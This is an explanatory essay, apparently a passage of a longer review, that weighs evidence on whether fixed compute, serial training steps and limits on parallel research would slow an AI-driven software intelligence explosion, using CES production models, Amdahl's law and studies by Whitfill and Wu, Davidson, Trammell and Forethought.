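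1. A negative power makes *L*ᵖ shrink as *L* grows. With *p* = −0.5, it is 0.1 for a hundred times as much labour and 0.01 for ten thousand times as much.
2. As *L* grows without limit, the labour term disappears and leaves *Y* = (1 − *a*)^(1/*p*) × *K*.
3. With *a* = 0.5 and *K* = 1, the ceiling is 2^(−1/*p*). That is 2² = 4 for *p* = −0.5 and 2⁵ = 32 for *p* = −0.2.

The table shows how quickly progress approaches the ceiling when *a* is 0.5 and the chips stay the same.

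| *p* | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |

Progress wouldn't stay at the ceiling either. Once extra labour stops adding to the research effort, the pace falls again because each new idea is still harder to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out that if *p* is negative, algorithms improve explosively only if proportional improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better. But then a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

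When *p* is exactly 0, there is no ceiling, but fixed compute still weakens the feedback. In their model, the returns to research are then multiplied by labour's weight, *a*. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If *a* is a third, the returns would have to exceed 3 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate, but the central estimates in Chan and colleagues' paper were between 1.2 and 1.9.

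### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of AI companies. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the more easily it can replace labour, the more compute per researcher a company should use in response. If the relative price of compute halved, a company would use six times as much per researcher with an elasticity of 2.58, 1.4 times as much with an elasticity of 0.5, and the same amount with an elasticity of zero.

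The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. This gives 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers come from the data company PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips.

They analysed these data in two ways and got opposite answers.

| What labour is combined with | Estimated elasticity | Standard error | Meaning |
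|---|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour and compute easily replace each other |
| Number of near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labour and experiments are almost useless without each other |

The estimated elasticity is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it were zero, a company with a fixed number of near-frontier experiments would gain nothing from adding researchers.

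The difference comes from whether compute is priced per calculation or per experiment close to the size of a frontier model. The price of a calculation fell sharply while companies spent a larger share of their research budgets on compute, as they would if it could replace labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment close to their size rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a larger share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

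There is good reason to distrust the result for total compute, because accounting for the size of frontier models reversed it. That adjustment should have made little difference if total compute were the right measure. The result is also unstable. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar answers, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Values below 1 mean that labour and compute are complements, although with a standard error of 0.10, the true value could also be 1.

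A worse problem with the near-zero estimate is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In their data, the number of frontier experiments a company can run therefore never changes, so the ratio of experiments to staff changes only through hiring. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumed ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which work outside the final runs cost nine times as much as the final runs, although the two sources probably separate research from training differently.

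So the study does little to narrow down the elasticity, but it does show that the answer depends on how large experiments have to be. Fixed compute may be a weak constraint if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, or a very strong one if they have to test ideas at close to full size.

### Whether better researchers could manage with the same chips

Tom Davidson defends the possibility of a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), partly in response to Epoch AI researchers who had taken an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. This corresponds to *p* of about −0.4 and a ceiling of less than six times the present pace. Davidson reports that estimates of *p* from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100 times the present pace.

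One of his replies is that such estimates reveal little about automated AI research, because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion might increase research labour by many powers of ten. In the formula with *a* = 0.5, doubling labour alone raises output 1.37-fold if *p* is −0.5, 1.40-fold if it is −0.2 and 1.41-fold if it is 0. These increases would be hard to tell apart in ordinary industrial data, but adding ever more labour could raise output at most 4-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second, and without limit in the third.

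Davidson adds that estimates show weaker bottlenecks over the long run, when factories have more time to adapt. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks. The industrial studies also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI systems could become cleverer and faster too. He cites a survey of eight human AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. These points weaken the case for a low ceiling on the speed-up, though eight guesses are not much evidence that the ceiling is high.

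Davidson also expects experiments to need less compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. The number of experiments therefore grows during the explosion and should not be treated as fixed. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms would not increase the number of those if the company kept using its gains to train more capable frontier models.

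Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing progress. According to growth rates cited by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the number of full-size runs the world's chips could perform would drop by about a quarter each year. But progress may have stayed steady either because researchers learned to extrapolate from smaller experiments, as Davidson thinks, or because the larger training runs themselves produced much of it.

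People who train large models have found that results from small experiments often don't hold at larger scales. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small experiments would not help much if a company still had to repeat them at full size before it could trust the results.

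Abundant labour could also help a company choose its experiments better. AI researchers could consider each idea at length, design more informative tests and stop failing runs early. Suppose that 5 of every 100 experiments succeed and all use the same amount of compute. A company that always picked the right five would get the same successes with a twentieth of the compute. Even perfect judgement couldn't reduce compute further unless the successful experiments themselves used less.

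Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 times the present pace implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks *p* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. He also points out that one route to better AI that avoids the bottleneck would be enough, and suggests better tools around existing models or AI-generated training data as candidates. He says labour can in principle replace compute entirely, because infinitely many AIs could do an experiment's arithmetic by thinking. He concedes that this is impractical. On fixed chips it would also be self-defeating, since an AI uses many calculations to work out the result of one by thinking.

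If Davidson's range for *p* is right, bottlenecks matter little at first but a great deal later. With 100 times the labour, progress is 6 times as fast if *p* is −0.2 and 10 times as fast if it is 0. With a million times the labour, the figures are 24 and 1,000. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Ho expects strong bottlenecks but still gives a similar outcome a chance of about 15 percent.

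### Algorithms that need large training runs

Even a company that needed no experiments would have to train a model with its new algorithms, and how much those algorithms help may depend on how much compute it has for training. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from data on 230 language models that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

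Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions had produced this gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its parts with older equivalents one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer parts saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings, including the change from the older design to the transformer, gave a 21.7-fold gain, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because some overlapped.

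They then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested: better data, better ways to split text into tokens, and "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. The total came to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

The missing gains might come from algorithms that help more as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target, which took both designs more compute.

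An invented example shows how the gap can widen without any new discovery. Suppose a transformer and an LSTM start with equal errors. Multiplying compute by some factor divides the transformer's error by that factor to the power 0.10 and the LSTM's by that factor to the power 0.08. After the transformer gets 10,000 times as much compute, the LSTM needs 100,000 times as much to match it, so the transformer is ten times as efficient. After a 100-million-fold increase, the transformer is 100 times as efficient. Someone who measured only the efficiency gain could easily think that researchers had made many new improvements between those two points.

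Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trends to about 10²² FLOP, a typical training budget for a notable AI model in 2023, and obtained these gains over an LSTM.

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
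| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The better balance comes from research published in 2022, known as "Chinchilla" after the model it produced. Earlier advice was to spend additional compute mainly on bigger models, but Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow equally. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs and more in large ones. The new balance and the transformer together account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured in doublings.

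With 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over the same time. The rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. If a company trains mixture-of-experts transformers on ever more compute, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

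If much of the measured progress in software came from growing training runs, automated researchers with a fixed training budget would achieve less than the historical returns to research imply. However, Ho thinks recent software progress has been closer to tenfold a year than the threefold used in some calculations, which would make a software intelligence explosion more likely. On balance, he finds such an explosion less likely than he did before, but still possible.

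Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusive that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales, but their experiments are too small to settle how strongly. The largest model had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The 352-fold figure comes from extending the trend across several powers of ten in compute, so a small error in the slope would change it a great deal. The LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have on transformers. Even with the extrapolation, the total falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5.

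### What happens if training compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how dependence on scale could stop the loop. Let *A* be the quality of algorithms, *T* training compute and *C* capability. Many models assume that *C* = *A* × *T*, so doubling *A* always doubles capability. In the extreme case,

> *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then help only as long as *A* is below *T*.

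| Algorithms, *A* | Training compute, *T* | Capability if *C* = *A* × *T* | Capability if *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |

With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect. Automated researchers might keep inventing better algorithms, but the company's models would stop improving. The unused algorithms would become useful if the company later got more chips. In the table, doubling training compute from 10 to 20 quadruples capability when better algorithms are already available.

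Recent models show that the extreme case is too strict. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5 was more capable. But OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI therefore got around the limit on training compute while using more compute for experiments, which a company with a fixed stock of chips could not do.

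Past algorithms may also have favoured large training runs because compute was growing. A company that expects ten times as much compute in two years has good reason to look for algorithms that work well at that size, but little reason to look for ones that would work only on machines nobody can afford, which it could not test anyway. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, researchers would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for this tendency to invent what current circumstances make valuable.

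This reply is plausible, and the human brain is some evidence for it. By the earlier estimate, a person learns with about 10²⁴ FLOP, less than many frontier training runs use. Much better learning with modest computing power therefore seems physically possible, even if evolution did part of the work in advance. But nobody knows how hard such methods are to find. Ho suspects they are quite hard to find, because otherwise people would probably have found them already. For years, university researchers have had a strong incentive to look for them, although with far less labour than an automated company would have.

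### How much of the progress comes from better data

A model's training data may matter more than its algorithms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress is progress in data. Companies used to train on raw text from the web, but now they filter it heavily, add synthetic text and pay specialists to produce examples of the tasks they want models to do. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

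Ho points out that if software efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models' designs seem too similar to explain such a gain. Better data could explain it. Data from stronger models can greatly improve weaker ones. DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT, learned from the original and kept 97 percent of its ability with about 3 percent of the training compute. But that 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, and copying a strong model does not by itself produce a stronger one.

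Direct comparisons of training data suggest smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most historical collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although its newest collection was reportedly ten times better. Ho notes that some studies found very fast software progress even after trying to exclude models trained on synthetic data or other models' output. He concludes that both data and scale matter, but that neither clearly explains all of the measured progress.

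If Millidge is right, an automated company could sustain its own progress only if AI systems can make the data. If human specialists have to make it, the company would need more of their work as progress continued. AI systems might be able to write the exercises and check the answers, most easily in programming and mathematics. This could improve models without larger training runs, so Gundlach and colleagues' limit would matter less. Generating the data would still take chips, and AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company will set aside 20 percent of its compute for it.

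Cunningham and colleagues write that filtering data probably gives a one-time boost, but that companies may be able to keep expanding the production of new data for later stages of training. They also cite an argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would ease a shortage of data.

### Experiments that could measure the bottlenecks

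An AI company could measure how well labour replaces compute by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of each. Companies normally give their best teams the most chips, so without random assignment it is hard to tell whether the people or the chips produced the results. Cunningham and colleagues propose such an experiment but acknowledge that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

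The survey would help establish the relative importance of labour and compute today, but it could not reveal the ceiling, because doubling labour has almost the same effect whether the ceiling is 4 or infinite, as calculated earlier. At 100 times the labour, the pace ranges from 3.3 to 10 depending on the ceiling, a difference that a good experiment might detect. A company could not hire people on that scale for a test, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents for a few teams.

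Researchers would have to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons with much larger models to find out how much algorithms depend on scale. Ho also wants experiments on better data and on the later stages of training, which that study did not test. Only a few companies have enough chips to run such tests on models near frontier size, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised experiment and measurements at several scales among the data they would like companies to produce.

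In an earlier, smaller test, published in July, METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that each 1 percent of extra speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people's returns fell much more slowly.

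The agents' results come from a single run on one small task. METR also combined the cost of running the agents with the cost of their experiments, so the results don't distinguish a shortage of labour from a shortage of compute. But a larger budget could buy more of both, and the agents still stopped making much progress. On this task, they seem to have run out of good ideas before a lack of chips could limit them.

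## Machine speed and the limits of parallel work

Buying more chips lets a company run more experiments at once but doesn't make any single experiment finish sooner. An AI company's chips together work far faster than a single chain of steps, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, or 116 million a second. They also cite a benchmark of AI research tasks in which models wrote 500,000 tokens on average during runs of up to eight hours. An agent that took all eight hours would have averaged about 17 tokens a second, including the time spent waiting for its programs to run.

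Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researcher-days every day, although Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Twice as many chips would make that 40 million, but an agent writing 17 tokens a second would still take about a week to produce a line of reasoning ten million tokens long. A company can make one agent write faster by spreading the model over more chips, but only up to a point, because the chips then spend more of their time exchanging data.

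### The speed explosion

The best-known argument that faster computers could produce a singularity is about how quickly each AI thinks, not how many AIs there are. In this "speed explosion", which Chalmers took from Yudkowsky, AIs run on the computers they design. The first doubling of speed therefore takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 version, and in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) he traces the idea to Solomonoff and calls it the most compelling argument for expecting a singularity.

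Hutter accepts that hardware can't get faster forever, but he thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that further speedups could still lead to something close to a true singularity.

A more serious problem with the argument is that computing power and thinking speed are not the same thing. Since about 2005, processor clock speeds have risen only slowly, and most of the growth in computing power has come from more processors working side by side. Adding processors makes an AI think faster only if its thinking can be divided into parts that run at the same time.

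The argument also assumes that designing computers consists entirely of thinking. Suppose design work takes 18 months of the first doubling, and building and testing the new machines takes six months however fast the designers think. The doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and never less than six. After about four years, when speed would become infinite under the original argument, computers would be only eight times as fast. Progress would still be much quicker than before, but it would settle into ordinary exponential growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly concludes that faster-than-exponential growth in any feedback loop probably ends once each cycle can't get any shorter.

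### Speed and intelligence

Even if the speed explosion happened, it might not produce greater intelligence. Hutter imagines a society of simulated minds. If the minds and their simulated surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world has slowed down. People outside see everything in the simulation happen faster, but nobody in it has become cleverer. If the extra computing power adds inhabitants instead, the society may produce more inventions per year, although each member is no more capable than before.

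AI research most resembles the case in which a mind speeds up but its surroundings do not. Such a mind can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, but Hutter suspects there is a limit to what it can work out from limited information. If an AI researcher thinks 100 times as fast but its experiments run at their old speed, it has 100 times as long to think between results. At some point, another result would probably help it more than further thinking.

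*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the computer scientist Toby Walsh's variant of Vinge's example, in which a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. But a dog has no method for choosing chess moves that would work better with more time, whereas a chess program can use the time to examine more positions and find better moves. Hutter points out that many AI programs benefit from extra computing in this way, though on complicated learning problems they often stop improving before reaching the best possible result.

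The distinction between faster and cleverer AI matters less than it first appears when AI is used to improve AI. Even if speed doesn't make an AI cleverer, one that already does good research can use it to find a better algorithm in a week instead of a year, and that algorithm may then make its successor cleverer.

### Amdahl's law

Many copies of an AI can't always do what one faster copy could. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the reason in 1967. If a share *s* of a job consists of steps that have to follow one another, and the rest divides perfectly among *N* machines, then

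> speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

A project that would take one machine 100 days might include 10 days of steps that can't be split between machines. With 100 machines, the other 90 days of work would take 0.9 days, so the whole project would take 10.9 days and be about 9.2 times as fast. A million machines would still need slightly more than 10 days. Because the indivisible steps always take 10 days, no number of machines can make the project more than 10 times as fast.

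| Serial share of the project | Speed-up with 10 machines | With 100 | With 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Faster machines avoid this limit because they shorten the serial steps too. A hundred machines that were twice as fast would finish the project in 5.45 days.

Amdahl's law describes how much sooner extra machines can finish a fixed project. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people can use the extra machines to take on a bigger project instead. If only the divisible part of the project grows, 100 machines can do about 90 times as much work in the original 100 days. An AI company benefits from this when it tests 100 versions of a training method at once, but much less when each discovery has to build on the previous one.

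*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats human judgement as the serial part of work with AI agents. If people have to make a tenth of the decisions, the limit is again a tenfold speed-up, however many agents carry out the rest. Full automation would remove the wait for people, but decisions would still depend on earlier ones. An AI doing research, for example, would need the results of one experiment before it could choose the next.

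Amdahl's limit is also strict about what people do with the time they save. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out a more general ceiling for research in which AI can do only a share α of the tasks. With unlimited computing power, research capacity rises to at most

> *L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where *L* is the amount of human labour and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and σ is 0, the ceiling is 10 times *L*, the same factor as Amdahl's. If σ is 0.5, it is 100 times *L*. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones likewise names the strength of bottlenecks as one of the main things that determine how much AI speeds up research. The others are the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

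### Where AI research has to wait

The longest unavoidable wait in AI research is probably the training run, which can take three months or more according to Chan and colleagues. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also estimates about three months for the run, and one to two years between frontier models. If nothing could shorten the run, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up of the whole cycle to fourfold for a one-year cycle and eightfold for a two-year cycle.

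But better algorithms can shorten training. When a company doubles the efficiency of training, it can train a better model in the same time or an equally good model in half the time. In Forethought's central case, without retraining, software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the company uses one of the doublings to halve the length of its training runs. Progress still accelerates, but somewhat more slowly.

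The delay is larger if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have time to shorten their training runs. Forethought also modelled this case, with software progress starting at about ten times its 2025 speed. The table shows the number of months until software reaches infinity in the model.

| Software doublings needed before progress is twice as fast | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
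|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought describes this as a rough research note. Its model leaves out improvements that don't require a new training run, such as better tools or more efficient ways of running a finished AI system. Chan and colleagues also mention that the same system could be improved repeatedly after its main training, but they say it is unclear how far this could go. They add that there is no direct evidence on how much waiting for training runs would slow progress.

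Reinforcement learning on long tasks creates another wait, because a model has to finish an attempt before training can use the result. If each attempt takes eight hours and the model needs 100 rounds of learning, each building on the last, training takes at least 800 hours, or 33 days. Running a thousand copies at once makes each round more informative but doesn't shorten it. If the model spends half of the eight hours waiting for other programs to finish, making it think ten times as fast only cuts each attempt to 4.4 hours. Developers can start a new round before the slowest attempts finish, but those attempts then come from an outdated version of the model.

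Some results also take time to appear. To find out whether a new agent can manage a long project without going wrong, a company has to let it work through one. The company can test many agents on many projects at once, but it can't test an agent on the last week of a project until the agent has done the earlier weeks.

### How far a training run can spread

Forethought's calculation works only if a company can divide training among enough chips. This is difficult because training adjusts a model in a long series of steps, each of which must finish before the next can begin. In each step, the chips process a batch of examples, passing signals through the network's layers in order and back again, and then combine their results.

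Larger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra examples hardly improve each step. A company can also divide the layers, or the calculations inside a layer, among different chips. The chips then have to exchange more data, and even a tiny exchange involves a delay, called latency. If a run needed a million steps and each took at least a tenth of a second regardless of the number of chips, the run would take at least about 28 hours. Chips and connections that completed each step twice as fast would cut that minimum to about 14 hours.

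*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates where these problems become serious for clusters of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022. In training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP, a growing share of the chips' computing power goes unused while they wait for data. At about 10³¹ FLOP, a run reaches a "latency wall" and becomes infeasible. These figures depend on the hardware and training methods of the time, and both can improve.

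Companies would run short of chips long before they reached that wall. The example cluster of 200,000 accelerators, kept 40 percent busy, would take about four years to perform even 10²⁸ FLOP. But the limits could matter much sooner to a company that wants to finish its training runs in days instead of months, since fewer steps fit into a shorter run. Forethought's model starts with a 100-day run of 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times the size at which H100 clusters become less efficient, and assumes that later runs can become much shorter. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training cannot be split up well enough to run in parallel.

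### A ceiling on useful parallel effort

Amdahl's law takes the division of work as given, but in research, working out how to divide the work is part of the job. In July 2026, the economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI added this problem to the usual models of automated research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell (2026) begins by contrasting research with production. A company that doubles all its factories, workers and materials can double its output by doing everything twice, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve hardly more than one team would.

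In the usual models, doubling the number of researchers may speed up progress by much less than a factor of two, because some work is duplicated. But each further doubling raises the speed of progress by the same percentage, so enough researchers could produce any speed-up. Trammell considers this implausible. If a robot factory hired unlimited engineers, its productivity still would not double in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

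He therefore puts a ceiling on the effort that research can use at any one time:

> useful research effort = the smaller of (research inputs, parallelization technology)

"Parallelization technology" means anything that lets people or AIs divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples would include an accurate simulation of the robot factory, in which many engineers could test changes at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

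Serial depth and coordination limit how much parallel work can help. Serial depth is the number of steps in a task that have to follow one another, as in a training run. A company could not avoid these steps by trying every possible model at once, even with unlimited chips. If each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were only a single bit, there would still be 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions to try, far more than anyone could store. Coordination matters because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

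What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the ceiling makes no difference.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology that the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

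An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each generation of AI is 50 percent better than the last and takes 50 percent more research to produce, while the number of available AI researchers doubles every generation. The first generation takes 12 months, and at that point the company can use all its researchers.

| Growth in usable researchers per generation | Length of the fifth generation | Time to infinity in the formula |
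|---|---|---|
| 100% (all of them) | 3.8 months | 4 years |
| 75% | 6.5 months | 7 years |
| 50% | 12 months | never |

The same company, with the same AI and equally difficult research, could therefore see an explosion in four years, in seven years or not at all. Trammell thinks a simple shortage of researchers has usually held back progress, so the returns to research measured so far can't show which will happen. If algorithms had improved more slowly than research inputs, an explosion on fixed inputs would be impossible in his model. Since some estimates suggest that algorithms improved faster, the outcome depends on a quantity that researchers have barely studied.

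Even without a ceiling, the date depends heavily on how well researchers work in parallel. Chan and colleagues estimate that progress could be ten times faster after a year and a half, based on averages from three fields of AI research. Those averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a "stepping-on-toes effect", in which duplication and poor coordination make twice as many researchers less than twice as productive. The 2.6 figure is hard to reconcile with that effect, and may partly reflect the growth of computing power over the same period.

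The tenfold acceleration takes about six years if we use the 23 percent gain per doubling from Forethought's simulation and keep Chan and colleagues' values for returns to research and starting speed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour and that some problems must be solved in sequence.

### Why AI teams may coordinate better than people

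Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and gives several reasons why AI researchers might work in parallel better than people do. New copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and the same record of the project, so they don't need years of training. They can share code and experimental results directly. They also presumably won't leave to start a competing company. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore raise the limit on parallel work a lot at once, though there would still be a limit.

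OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that thousands of agents can contribute to one project, but it doesn't show how many the project needed. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that developers often coordinate agents by giving them fixed roles. It predicts that companies will train agents for teamwork as tasks get longer, because agents perform better when they share what they have learned and avoid duplicating work.

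Using identical copies of one model also has a disadvantage, because they tend to share the same biases and overlook the same possibilities. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr. Today's AI agents are much less varied than a human team of the same size, but he expects developers will eventually be able to increase their variety.

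Variety matters most when nobody knows which approach will work. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modelled this problem for the US Air Force and supported running competing projects in the early, cheaper stages of development. Suppose each approach takes three months and has a 20 percent chance of success. Trying them one at a time would take 15 months on average, or five attempts. Ten teams trying ten independent approaches would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success after three months, though adding more teams would not shorten those three months. If the ten teams shared the same flaws, so that they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 20 percent.

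Better judgement avoids much of the problem, because a researcher who starts with the right experiment needs fewer rounds. Trammell expects AI systems' judgement to improve much faster than people's can. If an AI's better judgement cut the number of rounds from ten to two, the work would go five times as fast without extra researchers or faster chips.

### Measuring the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and see whether that size changes.

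The test has to distinguish between the inefficiency of parallel work and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. One way would be to compare 1,000 agents working for one day with 100 agents working for ten days, giving both groups the same starting program and total computing budget. Both groups would start with the same improvements left to find, so if the smaller group got much further, it would be because it had more time to build on earlier results. METR's NanoGPT test varied the agents' budget, so it can't separate these two effects.

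The history of the NanoGPT contest could also help. If most of the improvements work independently, a large team could have found them in parallel. If many work only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to discover them in order. Either result would come from one small model, and research on frontier models may be structured differently.

### When faster chips would be needed

By Amdahl's law, progress can become ten times faster only if the steps that can't be shortened take up less than a tenth of current research time. For a thousandfold speed-up, they must take up less than a thousandth. More chips could bring a company with an 18-month cycle and a fixed three-month training run close to a sixfold speed-up, but not past it.

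The company would then have to shorten the chain of steps or finish each step faster. Better software can do some of both, for instance through training methods that need fewer steps or smaller models that generate text faster. Faster chips become necessary only when software can't do enough. Faster calculations, memory access and connections between chips would then matter, because each reduces the time a step takes.

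An intelligence explosion that compressed a few years of progress into one year might therefore not need unusually fast chips, if companies had enough ordinary ones and kept making training more efficient. Compressing decades into months would be much harder without faster chips. No chip could make progress infinitely fast, because every step takes some time.

Companies that are short of computing power have good reason to buy the chips that do the most calculations per dollar. But if automated researchers spent most of their time waiting for training steps to finish one after another, a chip that finished each step twice as fast could be the better purchase, even if it did half as many calculations for the same price.

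## Making more chips, data centres and electricity

Most of the arguments so far assume a fixed stock of chips, but AI companies keep buying more. AI could also help people design better chips and build more of them. If better software alone can't keep progress accelerating, better software combined with more and better chips might.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought separates the feedback into three loops:

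- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, and the improved AI runs on the chips that a company already has.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs chips that do more calculations for the same money or electricity.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots help to build chip factories, data centres and power stations, so there are more chips to run AI on.

A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop. An AI-technology intelligence explosion adds better chips, and a full-stack intelligence explosion also adds more factories to make them.

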